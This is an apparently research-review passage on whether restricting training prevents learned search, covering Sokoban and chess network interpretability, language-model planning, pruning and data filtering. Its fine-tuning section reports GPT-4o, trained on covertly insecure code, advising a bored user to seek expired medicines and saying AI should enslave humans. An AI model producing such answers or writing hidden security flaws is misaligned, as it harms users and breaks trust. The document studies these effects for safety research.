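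The CoinRun agent doesn't refute the reply, because its training was narrow in only one respect. The coin never moved, but the layouts varied widely, and this variety made the agent good at reaching the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and a few rules for running and jumping might explain everything the agent did. Even so, task restriction could help here only if it limited the layouts as well as the coin's position.

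Limiting the number of layouts only partly works. Networks trained on 100 CoinRun levels still solved two thirds of new ones, so an agent trained on few layouts with the coin in a fixed place could be moderately competent and still have the wrong goal. Incompetence can also be dangerous. A delivery robot can freeze in an unfamiliar corridor without hurting anyone, but a car that freezes on a motorway could kill someone.

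A broadly pretrained model is more likely to resemble the CoinRun agent than the memorizing one. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a dialogue in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When they gave it "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" before giving an answer. The examples were narrow enough to suggest the wrong goal, but the model's ability to hold a dialogue and do arithmetic came from pretraining. Narrow fine-tuning could have the same effect if it limits the evidence about the goal and leaves the abilities in place.

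### Which variation to cut

These results suggest that a designer should cut variety in the surroundings but keep variety in whatever separates the intended goal from its likely proxies. Suppose a hospital wants a robot to take medicine to patients in one building. The robot doesn't need to train in other buildings, and leaving them out should make it less capable there. But if a nurse always stands beside the right patient during training, the robot may learn to find the nurse instead. The designer should move the nurse around, send the robot to every bed, and let some training runs last as long as a real shift. Training should also include the random variation the robot will meet at work, because without it the robot may learn a routine that fails there.

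Some evidence suggests that training on few layouts can limit an agent even when the goal's position varies. Cobbe and colleagues made a harder version of CoinRun with coins scattered over many platforms. Agents trained on 100 of these levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones.

However, correcting the goal partly works against the original purpose of task restriction. An agent that reaches the coin wherever it lies can aim at many different places, which is a modest form of retargetability. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent needs a world model if it can reliably achieve many goals that take enough steps. The robot could still manage with twenty memorized routes in a single building with twenty beds, but it probably could not memorize the routes for a thousand buildings. Fixing the layout may therefore allow the goal to vary without much risk of producing search.

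This strategy requires the designer to guess which proxies the agent might learn. High-regret training reduces this guesswork only if the simulator can produce levels that expose the wrong goal. None of these experiments varied both the number of layouts and the share of levels that distinguish the right goal from a proxy, so nobody knows how few layouts an agent can train on and still learn the right goal.

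## What inspection finds inside networks trained on a single game

Solve rates on new levels don't show how a network chooses its moves, so researchers have examined the internal activity of networks trained only on Sokoban or only on chess. If such a network searches, restricting a system to one domain is not enough to prevent search.

Researchers rely mainly on two techniques, probing and intervention. A probe is a small, usually linear model that they train to predict something about the future, such as where a box will go, from the network's internal activity. An accurate probe shows that the activity contains this information, but the network might not use it. To check, researchers alter the activity so that it encodes a different plan, then see whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

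### A plan for the boxes

The most thoroughly studied network has the design that did best in Guez and colleagues' Sokoban experiments. It runs through its three layers three times before each move and carries its internal activity over to the next move, so it can continue working on a plan as it plays. It has no built-in search or model of the game's rules.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a copy with 1.29 million weights on Guez and colleagues' full set of 900,000 levels. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for each box it put on a target, and lost 0.1 points per step.

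The main probe reads the activity at one square and predicts whether a box will next move from there and in which direction. It correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. When the researchers altered the activity to encode a different direction, the box went that way in 49% of cases. Many of the failures were pushes that would have left the box stuck. In 82.5% of cases, at least one of the three alternative directions worked. By the same measure, interventions on the player's planned route succeeded only 21% of the time, so the plan seems to be mainly about the boxes.

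The player also sometimes "paces", walking in a circle without touching a box, which loses points. Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level, when the plan was worse than usual, and that the plan improved faster during them than at comparable moments. Making the player wait six steps before its first move eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with an option to stand still at a lower penalty, it replaced many of its circles with waiting. These results are good evidence that the network learned to delay its moves to gain computing time.

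Waiting also raised the success rate, as Guez and colleagues had found, largely by preventing hasty pushes. In the levels that the network solved only with six steps of waiting, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait.

### Searching from both ends

A network can have a plan without searching for it, since it might produce a whole sequence of moves by rule. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked at how the plan forms in a network of the same design. They probed each stage of the computation and saw routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. This resembles bidirectional search, which is efficient because two short searches can meet in the middle. In some levels the network first planned a direct route for a box, then replaced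 it with a longer one when the direct route was blocked.

These are selected examples, and Bush and colleagues call this part of their analysis qualitative. Their interventions are stronger evidence. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long one. They edited the network's activity to suppress the short route and write in the first step of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the player took its long route 99% of the time and pushed the box the long way 81% of the time. Random changes of similar size had the same effects 28% and 4% of the time.

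The researchers also saved a copy of the network every million steps early in training. The copies whose plans they could decode best with probes generally gained the most from extra computing time, as one would expect if the network used that time to improve its plan.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had been more doubtful that the network used search. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the best. They concluded with low confidence that the network did not do this, because they could not find a value attached to each plan, and the extra time the network needed for a level did not match the work a standard search algorithm needed for it.

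### The procedure step by step

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, identified much of the mechanism in the network's weights. It found that 59 of the network's 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board, hold the plan, and named these path channels. In a "box right" channel, a high number on a square means that the network will push a box right from that square, so the plan can be read without a probe.

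To plan a box's path to its target, the network first marks a few squares next to each, which gives it a short piece of path at both ends. Plan-extension kernels, which are small grids of weights that the network applies in the same way at every square, then extend these pieces one square at a time, forward from the box or backward from the target. Some kernels extend the path straight ahead and others turn a corner. The straight ones have larger weights, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

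Walls put negative numbers into the path channels, which block paths from running through them. The kernels that extend a path also carry these negative numbers back along it, so a path that ends at a wall fades from the far end. Another path can then grow in its place, which amounts to backtracking. Where two routes compete on one square, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger route remains. Other channels then extract the player's next move from the remaining plan.

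Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by damaging parts of the network. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 58%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. When they removed the connections through which two directions compete, both routes stayed active. In cases where a path had faded next to a negative number, they also made that number positive, which kept the path from fading 85% of the time in the channels that store distant moves and 49% of the time in those that store imminent ones. Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same main structures.

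On this evidence, the new study calls the network a mesa-optimizer, and an agentic one because it acts in an environment instead of only making predictions. This reverses the tentative conclusion of 2024, but the new study found competing routes that are active at the same time and a mechanism that selects between them, which the earlier study had not.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires the objective to be explicitly represented, which is harder to satisfy. The numbers in the path channels behave somewhat like values, since targets raise them and obstacles lower them. But they do not include the penalty for each step, and the network usually takes the shorter route only because a shorter path connects sooner. When the researchers planted two partial paths that each lacked two squares, the network chose the one with 13 squares over the one with seven. So the network does search,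 in a reasonable sense of the word, but its objective is rough and partly implicit in how quickly paths connect.

The account also does not explain how the network decides which box to work on, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the route the network chooses.

### Larger boards and extra boxes

The network trained only on small boards with four boxes, so larger puzzles test how far its procedure generalizes. Its final stage accepts only the original board size, so in the 2024 study Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that stage with a much simpler readout and tried the network on puzzles from other collections.

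| Size of puzzle | Puzzles tried | Solved | Share solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within the training limits | 486 | 221 | 45% |
| One side longer than 10 | 203 | 38 | 19% |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 484 | 64 | 13% |

The largest puzzles it solved had three to four times the area of the training levels and three to four times as many boxes. The shares are low partly because the new readout chose the same move as the original stage only 78% of the time on medium-difficulty levels. Bush and colleagues also found that their network formed plans when boards had added boxes and targets, when walls appeared or disappeared during play, and even when there was no player.

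The network solved simple zigzag corridors on boards up to 15 by 15 but failed on anything larger, however much time it had. The later study traced this failure to values in the path channels shrinking as a path gets longer. Increasing the relevant weights by 20% gave strong evidence for this mechanism, because the network could then solve zigzags up to 25 by 25 and a 40-by-40 version of another level. Larger increases could make the plans chaotic.

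Training on one game at one board size therefore produced a procedure that works on much larger boards. But the procedure is still specific to Sokoban. For example, a kernel that extends a path one square to the right encodes what a push does in that game. The procedure is retargetable in a modest sense, since it can aim at a target anywhere on the board, but its only possible goals are places to put boxes.

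Memory may make this kind of planning easier to learn. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports that Sokoban networks that carry activity over between moves do best with two to four layers, while networks without this memory benefit from more layers. But removing the memory would not reliably prevent planning, because Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a ResNet, a standard design without such memory.

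### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies its policy network, which proposes moves, with the tree search switched off. The network is a transformer with 109 million weights that keeps a separate internal representation for each of the 64 squares. It chooses each move in a single pass, yet has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

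The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a smaller version does not. They count each side's turn as one move, so the "third move" is the player's second turn.

For each puzzle, the researchers altered the board slightly, for example by removing one piece, so that the network chose a different move. They then copied the activity for a single square from the altered board into the network's computation for the original. If this changes the network's choice, that square held information the choice depends on. The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activity in one of the later layers had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. In the same layer, the most influential of the 61 squares not directly involved had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to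 about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting just one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, was enough to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less. A probe could predict the third move with 92% accuracy.

These results come from puzzles chosen because look-ahead was likely, and the researchers do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. The effects were also weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the one the player had just moved to than when it landed on the same square, as in the capture of a sacrificed piece.

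The finding supports the suspicion of a co-author of the 2019 paper that AlphaZero's network was already doing some search itself. But it is weaker evidence about the effect of varied training than the Sokoban results, because Leela's policy network, unlike the Sokoban network, had a search to imitate. It learns to match how often a tree search visited each move (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025). It may have developed look-ahead because of that imitation, and not because chess positions are so varied.

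*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth turns. The signs of look-ahead were weaker for later moves. A probe could still predict the seventh move better than chance, but not well. In 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good lines of play, disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to begin the other, as one would expect if the network weighs alternatives.

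Cruz admits that the study can't establish whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. Some of the network's components respond mainly when checkmate is near and others mainly when it is not, which suggests a collection of specialized mechanisms. But the same components seem to handle the third, fifth and seventh moves in similar ways, so the network has not simply memorized a separate rule for each distance.

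*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the computation of a newer Leela network into features, which are patterns of activity with a recognizable meaning. Many of the features are plainly about chess, such as one for the squares that an enemy rook defends. The network appears to evaluate candidate moves largely in parallel, since the 100 features that most affected each of its two top-ranked moves overlapped by only about 7%. Any network that scores moves compares options in some sense, so this alone would be poor evidence of search, but the researchers also found a case of the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described.

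Lin and colleagues traced one mistake in detail. A queen move gave immediate checkmate, but the network gave it a probability of only 29%, less than it gave a pawn capture. Switching off the feature that detected one of the player's own pawns near the king raised the queen move's probability to 91%. They conclude that the network was overvaluing its defences.

### Solutions that do not reach the output

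Sandmann and colleagues found that such mistakes are common. They fed the activity at each layer of Leela's original policy network directly into its output stage, to see which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an inner layer gives the correct move but the final output does not. In 46% of these puzzles, the correct line ends in checkmate.

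The look-ahead still works in these puzzles. The square of the third move is unusually important, as before, and a probe predicts that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the puzzles the network solves. But the last layers favour safer moves. Most of the correct solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of the forgotten puzzles the network chooses a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activity near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, the same kind of change raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network failed some puzzles it had previously solved.

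The network probably gets these rare positions wrong because caution helps in most games, and it stays cautious even where caution loses. The training objective did not cause the errors, since the tree search would have put an average of 93% of its visits on the correct move if these positions had come up in training.

Leela's network fails thousands of problems that require looking ahead even though its look-ahead is working normally, and a small internal change lets it solve most of them. This makes behavioural tests of task restriction harder to interpret, because a company that trains a narrow system can't take its failures on such problems as proof that it does not search.

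### The edge of the domain

Researchers can use chess variants to test a chess network just outside its training. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a different transformer to copy the moves that Stockfish, a leading chess program, chose in over 500 million positions. They tested it on Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and on Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. In each variant, the transformer also played a tournament against five weakened versions of a conventional chess program.

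| Game | Legal moves | Place among six players | Lichess rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard chess | 99.9% | 3rd | 1550 |
| Chess960 | 99.4% | 5th | 1571 |
| Horde | 96.0% | 6th | 1178 |

The network generalised the rules much better than the strategy. On artificial boards crowded with knights and rooks, 90% of its moves were still legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice. The conventional programs search afresh in every position, so shuffling the back row hardly affects them. Mészáros and colleagues measured only behaviour, which doesn't show why the network plays Horde badly. Its look-ahead might fail there, it might misjudge the positions it foresees, or it might never look ahead, even in standard chess. Cruz suggests inspecting Leela under slightly changed rules, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

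### Domain-bound search and the untested case

Training on one domain with many instances can produce search. The Sokoban results are strong evidence of this, and the chess results also support it. Developers therefore can't assume that a system trained on only one game does not search. But the search that researchers have found falls well short of general-purpose search. It consists of box pushes, piece movements and threats to the king, and there is no evidence that it works outside the game.

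That is encouraging for task restriction, but less so than it may seem, because the Sokoban network receives only a board and can output only four moves. Nobody could give it a different kind of problem even if its internal procedure were more general. A better test would be to train it further on a second game and see whether it reuses its planning machinery, but none of these studies did that. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network of the same design that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they write that it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

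The larger gap is that nobody appears to have looked inside a network trained on few levels, such as Guez and colleagues' smaller sets, to see whether it has path channels, a table of memorized moves, or both. The Sokoban networks trained on hundreds of thousands of levels, and Leela trained on a vast number of games against itself. So the 2019 argument's central prediction, that fewer instances should mean less search, has not been tested by inspecting networks' internal mechanisms.

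The experiment would take fairly little compute and labor, because the network is small, its code is public, and Taufeeque and colleagues have already automated most of the search for path channels. Researchers could train copies on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 900,000 levels and compare their internal structure. They would also need to check that each copy had learned to solve its own training levels, because a network that plays badly may lack a plan simply because it has learned very little.

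In the standard network, the connections that make competing routes suppress each other had formed after 19 million steps, less than 1% of its training. If attempts at a level lasted no more than 120 steps, as in the tests, the network had by then made over 150,000 attempts, and the levels were probably already far too varied to memorize. So this result probably doesn't show that search needs little training data.

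## Whether a broadly pretrained model can be made narrow

The Sokoban and chess networks started from random weights and trained only on their own game. Most specialised language models start from a broadly pretrained model, so narrow fine-tuning would have to remove or disable any general-purpose search that pretraining has already produced.

### Planning after broad pretraining

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model sometimes chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and pretraining scores them only on predicting the next one, so the model could have improvised most of the line and looked for a rhyme at the end. Given a first line about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Internal activity representing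 "rabbit" was already present at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model often ended on another rhyme, such as "habit", and the words leading up to it changed too.

That study examined a small number of poems in one closed model. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They averaged each model's activity at the end of lines that rhyme with one sound and subtracted the average for another sound. They then added a multiple of the difference to the model's activity at a single point at the end of a new first line. Except for the models that were worst at rhyming, the models switched to the new sound about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. For example, after a line ending in "wing", Google's Gemma 2 9B finished the couplet with "where true joy will sing". When the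 researchers steered it towards words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues also deleted the first line and the last word of each couplet and had each model fill in the missing word. All 23 models supplied the original rhyming word more often than chance, even though nothing in the remaining text required a rhyme. This suggests that the earlier words in the line were already leading up to that word.

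Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found less planning in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. One of their tests used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". The 14-billion-weight model usually chose correctly, while the two smallest always wrote "a". In couplets, the researchers could change a larger model's rhyme by steering it, but the rest of the new second line fit the new rhyme no better than the old line did. They conclude that even the 14-billion-weight model rarely plans several tokens ahead.

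A model can also contain information about a coming rhyme without using it. Ma and Rui (2026, *Where's the Plan?*) trained probes on the activity at the line break. In the largest Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, the probes could often predict the word that would end the second line. The researchers then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme, in up to 63% of attempts. The others, including a Llama model with 70 billion weights, kept using the last word of the first line, which a model can do without selecting a rhyming word in advance.

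Planning seems to be similarly short-range when a model reasons in writing. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activity at each step of its reasoning. One task was to decide whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a sequence. The probes did little better than guessing until the model had counted the last digit, when their accuracy rose above 90%. A model could still search in its written reasoning, working out the plan as it writes.

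Broadly pretrained models do some planning, but these studies found nothing that resembles general-purpose search. Hanna and Ameisen describe the planning abilities as piecemeal, with different mechanisms for different tasks. Maar and colleagues likewise found that Gemma 2 9B uses different components for rhymes and for answers to questions. Larger models generally planned more, so leading commercial models may plan more than the ones studied. None of the studies compared these models with one pretrained on narrow text, so they can't show that broad pretraining caused the planning.

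Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining may do little to encourage planning. If the model would have written "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies the correct "an", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake, but in reinforcement learning it does. If they are right, later training could add considerably to a model's planning, and a developer might prevent some of that increase by keeping the later training narrow, even after broad pretraining.

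### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Fine-tuning on one task can change a model's behaviour on many others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an unmentioned security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. It advised a bored user to look for expired medicines that might make them woozy, and stated that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

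Control experiments suggest that training on insecure code causes broad misalignment only when the assistant appears to be writing the code to harm the user. Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. This model did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did one trained on secure code.

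The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on even narrower data, number sequences in which numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, came up often. This model also gave misaligned answers, mainly when a question's format resembled the training data. Similarly, the original insecure-code model gave misaligned answers more often when it had to format them as code. A specialised product mostly receives requests in its training format, so the effect could be strongest in ordinary use.

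The effect is stronger in more capable models, which is the most troubling result for task restriction. It was nearly absent in weaker models, but occurred in about 20% of cases in GPT-4o and about 50% in GPT-4.1. Programming exercises contain nothing about enslaving humans or misusing medicine, so the model must have learned about these things earlier. Fine-tuning apparently strengthened something like a malicious character, which pretraining had already connected to many subjects. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a model that had only been pretrained before the fine-tuning, so it doesn't depend on the training that companies use to make models helpful.

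This is strong evidence that narrow fine-tuning data does not keep changes in behaviour narrow. Betley and colleagues describe the misbehaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal. A fixed habit of giving malicious answers could explain it, so the result is not evidence about search.

### Reinforcement learning on one maths problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small pretrained model for mathematics, on a single problem, with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was correct. They compared the result with training on 1,209 problems, including that one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, a common mathematics test; on six mathematics tests, including MATH500; and on ARC-Easy, a set of questions outside mathematics.

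| Problems in training | MATH500 | Average of six maths tests | ARC-Easy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 | 48.0 |
| 1 | 73.6 | 35.7 | 55.8 |
| 1,209 | 73.6 | 35.9 | 42.2 |

Training on one problem improved the model's mathematics as much as training on 1,209 problems did, and it also improved the score on ARC-Easy, which the larger set did not. Nearly every problem the researchers tried had a large effect, except those on which the model rarely earned a reward. Training on a problem from one branch of mathematics also improved the model's results in others.

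The model had little new mathematics to learn from the problems. One was to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. Before training, the model could usually complete every step except the last, taking a cube root. The rewarded answer was slightly wrong, at 12.8 instead of 12.7.

The model memorized its training problem, approaching 100% accuracy on it within 100 steps. After well over a thousand steps, its written reasoning for that problem had become a multilingual jumble with the correct calculation mixed in. But it still wrote readable solutions to other problems, and its test scores had kept rising long after it mastered the training problem. In the experiments with small transformers, networks trained on very few tasks memorized them and never acquired a general method. This model already had a general method before it was trained on the single problem, and memorizing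 one answer did not remove it.

The model's scores improved more than its ability did. Wang and colleagues found that, for some problems and for the larger training set, much of the improvement may have come from correcting the format of the model's answers. Training that only encouraged more varied output, with no reward for correct answers, raised the MATH500 score by 27 points. This fits their view that the pretrained model could already reason well and needed only a little training to show it.

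### Selecting among existing abilities

If that view is correct, narrow training mainly changes which abilities a model uses. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Select and Improve*. They invented an arithmetic task in which scrambled symbols stand for numbers, so that the model couldn't simply use methods it had learned in pretraining. In half the problems, the model received a starting number and a series of operations, and had to find the result. In the other half, it received the result and had to find the starting number. Working forwards through the operations suits the first kind of problem, and working backwards from the result suits the second.

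The researchers fine-tuned copies of a small Qwen model on worked solutions to short problems, using only forward solutions for some copies, only backward solutions for others, and a random mixture for the rest. All the copies then solved about 80% of short problems. The researchers next used reinforcement learning to train them on longer problems.

| Solutions seen in fine-tuning | Longer problems solved after reinforcement learning |
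| --- | --- |
| Forward only | about 60% |
| Backward only | about 50% |
| Both | at least 95% |

During reinforcement learning, the copies that had seen both methods improved mainly by learning which one to use for each kind of problem. The copies with only one method did not learn a second. Reinforcement learning made existing methods more reliable only when the training problems were harder than those in the fine-tuning stage.

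In another run, 90% of the reinforcement-learning problems suited the forward method. The model then used that method about 90% of the time, but still solved nearly all problems of both kinds. Someone who saw only its usual output might wrongly conclude that it had almost lost the backward method. The run included some problems that suited the backward method, so it doesn't show whether the model would keep that method if trained without them.

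*Neural Thickets* (2026) suggests why so little training can be enough. In small models, very few small changes to the weights improve performance on a particular task, and developers need a method such as gradient descent to find them. In large, well-pretrained models, such changes are common. The researchers changed the weights at random many times, kept the best versions, and let them vote on each answer. This was competitive with standard forms of reinforcement learning. If a specialist's weights are so close to the general model's, a little more training could probably turn it back into a generalist or into a different specialist.

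The evidence for selection comes mostly from small models and short training runs. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. Long reinforcement learning on hard problems may therefore build abilities that the model did not get from pretraining, and a developer could avoid those by keeping this stage narrow. But none of these experiments removed a model's existing abilities by narrowing its training data.

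### Pruning and distillation

A developer can also try to remove the unwanted abilities by pruning or distillation. Pruning deletes parts of a trained network, usually those that matter least for the desired task, and developers often train the network further afterward to restore lost performance. Distillation trains a new, usually smaller network to match the output probabilities of a large one. If the large network has separate parts for separate skills, a developer could prune everything except the parts needed for one task.

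In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested this on small networks with two artificial skills. Each skill was to tell whether the number of ones in a set of nine bits was odd or even, with a different set for each skill. The researchers deleted the neurons that mattered least for the first skill, then briefly retrained the network on that skill. Even when they pruned as heavily as they could without losing the first skill, they could often still recover some of the second. How many neurons the skills shared depended on the network's random starting weights, so a developer could not know in advance whether pruning would separate them.

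They had more success when they prepared the network first. They trained it further on the first skill alone while minimizing

L + λ Σ<sub>g</sub> √(Σ<sub>i∈g</sub> θ<sub>i</sub>²)

where L is the error on the first skill, each group g contains the weights θ<sub>i</sub> of one neuron, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes all the weights of an unhelpful neuron towards zero together, so that the remaining skill gathers in fewer neurons. After this training and pruning, the researchers could no longer recover the second skill at any level of pruning. This is the clearest case here of a broadly trained network becoming narrow, although the network was tiny and its two skills had nothing in common but their form.

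Michaud and colleagues then compared ways to make a small language model for Python code. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion weights, and retrained it on Python. They also distilled new networks from an eight-billion-weight Llama model and trained others from random weights. For a given size and amount of training data, the pruned models predicted Python code best. The researchers call this result tentative because they did not fully tune each method.

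After some retraining, models in the same comparison that had lost random parts did about as well on Python as those that had lost the parts least relevant to it. If Python had its own set of neurons, random deletion should have done much more damage. Its features instead seem to be spread widely through the network, presumably among those for other subjects, which would make abilities harder to remove. Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned language models only on Python, so it is unknown how much else these models could still do.

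Pruning is attractive mainly because the smaller model inherits abilities from the original, but these could include learned search, so pruning may not make a model narrow. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed half the weights of an eight-billion-weight model in several ways and retrained the results on 50 billion tokens of general text. Their inherited abilities gave the pruned models a head start, and every one outperformed a network of the same design trained from random weights on the same tokens. With one method, the pruned model averaged 66.3% on eight tests, compared with 59.9% for the network trained from random weights.

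The head start shrank as the researchers removed more of the network, and it nearly vanished when they removed 81%. Very heavy pruning may therefore erase most of what pretraining produced. But a developer who prunes that heavily gains little over starting from random weights. Xu, Lu and colleagues also retrained on general text, so they did not test whether such a model would stay narrow.

Distillation seems safer in principle than pruning because the new network receives none of the large model's weights. If it trains only on the large model's outputs for Python code, it has no direct way to acquire abilities that do not affect those outputs. It could still learn to search if the outputs depend on search. Leela's chess network learned to match the results of a tree search and developed look-ahead, possibly for that reason. Nobody has compared pruned and distilled language models for planning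 outside the narrow task, so this advantage is still hypothetical.

### Removing topics from pretraining data

Developers can act earlier by leaving a subject out of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used a series of filters to remove text related to biological threats, then pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights each. The models trained on the filtered text knew much less about the subject, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

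The effect of filtering was also hard to undo. The filtered models were substantially resistant to fine-tuning on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after pretraining have usually failed within a few dozen steps of fine-tuning. The difference makes sense if those safeguards mostly teach a model not to use knowledge it still has, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject for the first time. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt.

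Other subjects may be harder to filter out. Hacking, for example, relies heavily on ordinary programming. A model that can read unfamiliar code, find mistakes and test its guesses can probably rediscover many attacks without having read about them. To prevent this, a developer might have to make the model worse at programming.

### Removing knowledge and removing search

There is good evidence that filtering can remove knowledge of a subject, but not that it can remove general-purpose search, because none of these studies measured whether a narrowed model could still plan towards goals outside its domain. O'Brien and colleagues' result gives some reason to expect that it could. Their filtered models lacked certain facts but could use them when the prompt supplied them, so they could still apply new information. Learned search could survive filtering in the same way, since it is also a method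 rather than a set of facts.

Filters select text by topic, but planning appears in text on many topics. A developer can find most documents about dangerous pathogens by searching for the pathogens' names and the relevant laboratory methods. But recipes, travel guides, detective stories and bug reports all describe people working towards goals. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that human-generated data might encourage mesa-optimizers. To remove every example of planning, a developer would have to discard much of the text that makes pretraining useful.

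Whether a developer can remove search after pretraining depends on how the model produces its general abilities. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. If these abilities come from many separate circuits, a developer could in principle keep the circuits for one job and discard the rest. If they come from a single general algorithm, a model that does one job well would need it too, so removing it would ruin the model. The piecemeal planning that Hanna and Ameisen found supports the first possibility, but they traced circuits only in models of up to 14 billion weights, and larger models might rely more on shared mechanisms.

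Researchers could test whether a narrowed model has lost its general planning ability by giving it planning problems from other domains, with every necessary fact in the prompt so that missing knowledge could not explain a failure. They would also need to train it briefly on a few such problems, and do the same with a network that had only ever trained on the narrow data. If the narrowed model improved much faster, it had probably kept some general planning ability from pretraining. The brief training is needed because failure alone is weak evidence that the ability is gone. Leela's network, for example, fails thousands of chess puzzles even though its inner layers already contain the solutions.

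## What specialised systems give up in capability

A specialist trained from random weights has no pretrained abilities to remove, but it learns only from the narrow data and may end up worse at its own job than a general model. This loss is hard to measure in real products because specialised and general systems usually differ in size, age and training method as well as breadth. Before their pruning experiments, Michaud and colleagues used an artificial task to isolate the effect of breadth.

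### A hard task without its easy parts

The task uses strings of zeros and ones. Each of a few "control" bits corresponds to a fixed set of other bits. When one control bit is on, the network must output whether that bit's set contains an odd or even number of ones. When several are on, it must do the same for their sets combined. The network must learn from examples which bits belong to each set.

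Suppose set A contains 1, 1, 0 and set B contains 0, 1, 0. If only A's control bit is on, the answer is "even", because there are two ones. If only B's is on, the answer is "odd". If both are on, there are three ones, so the answer is "odd". A network that has already computed the answers for A and B can combine them without counting the ones again, because an even number plus an odd number is always odd.

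The experiment used four sets of four bits, scattered among 64. In the hard task, all four control bits were on, so the answer depended on all 16 bits in those sets. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the hard task and the four easy ones, and another 40 on the hard task alone. Of the networks trained on the mixture, 27 learned the hard task within 2 billion samples, typically within 200 million. None of the networks trained on the hard task alone learned it within 2 billion samples, even though it made up all of their training data rather than a fifth.

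The hard task is difficult to learn directly because partial progress barely reduces a network's error. A network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant bits still does no better than guessing, since the last bit can reverse the answer. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose the four bits for an easy task. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the networks solve the easy tasks in their first hidden layer and combine the four answers in their second, so that the hard task depends on only four values.

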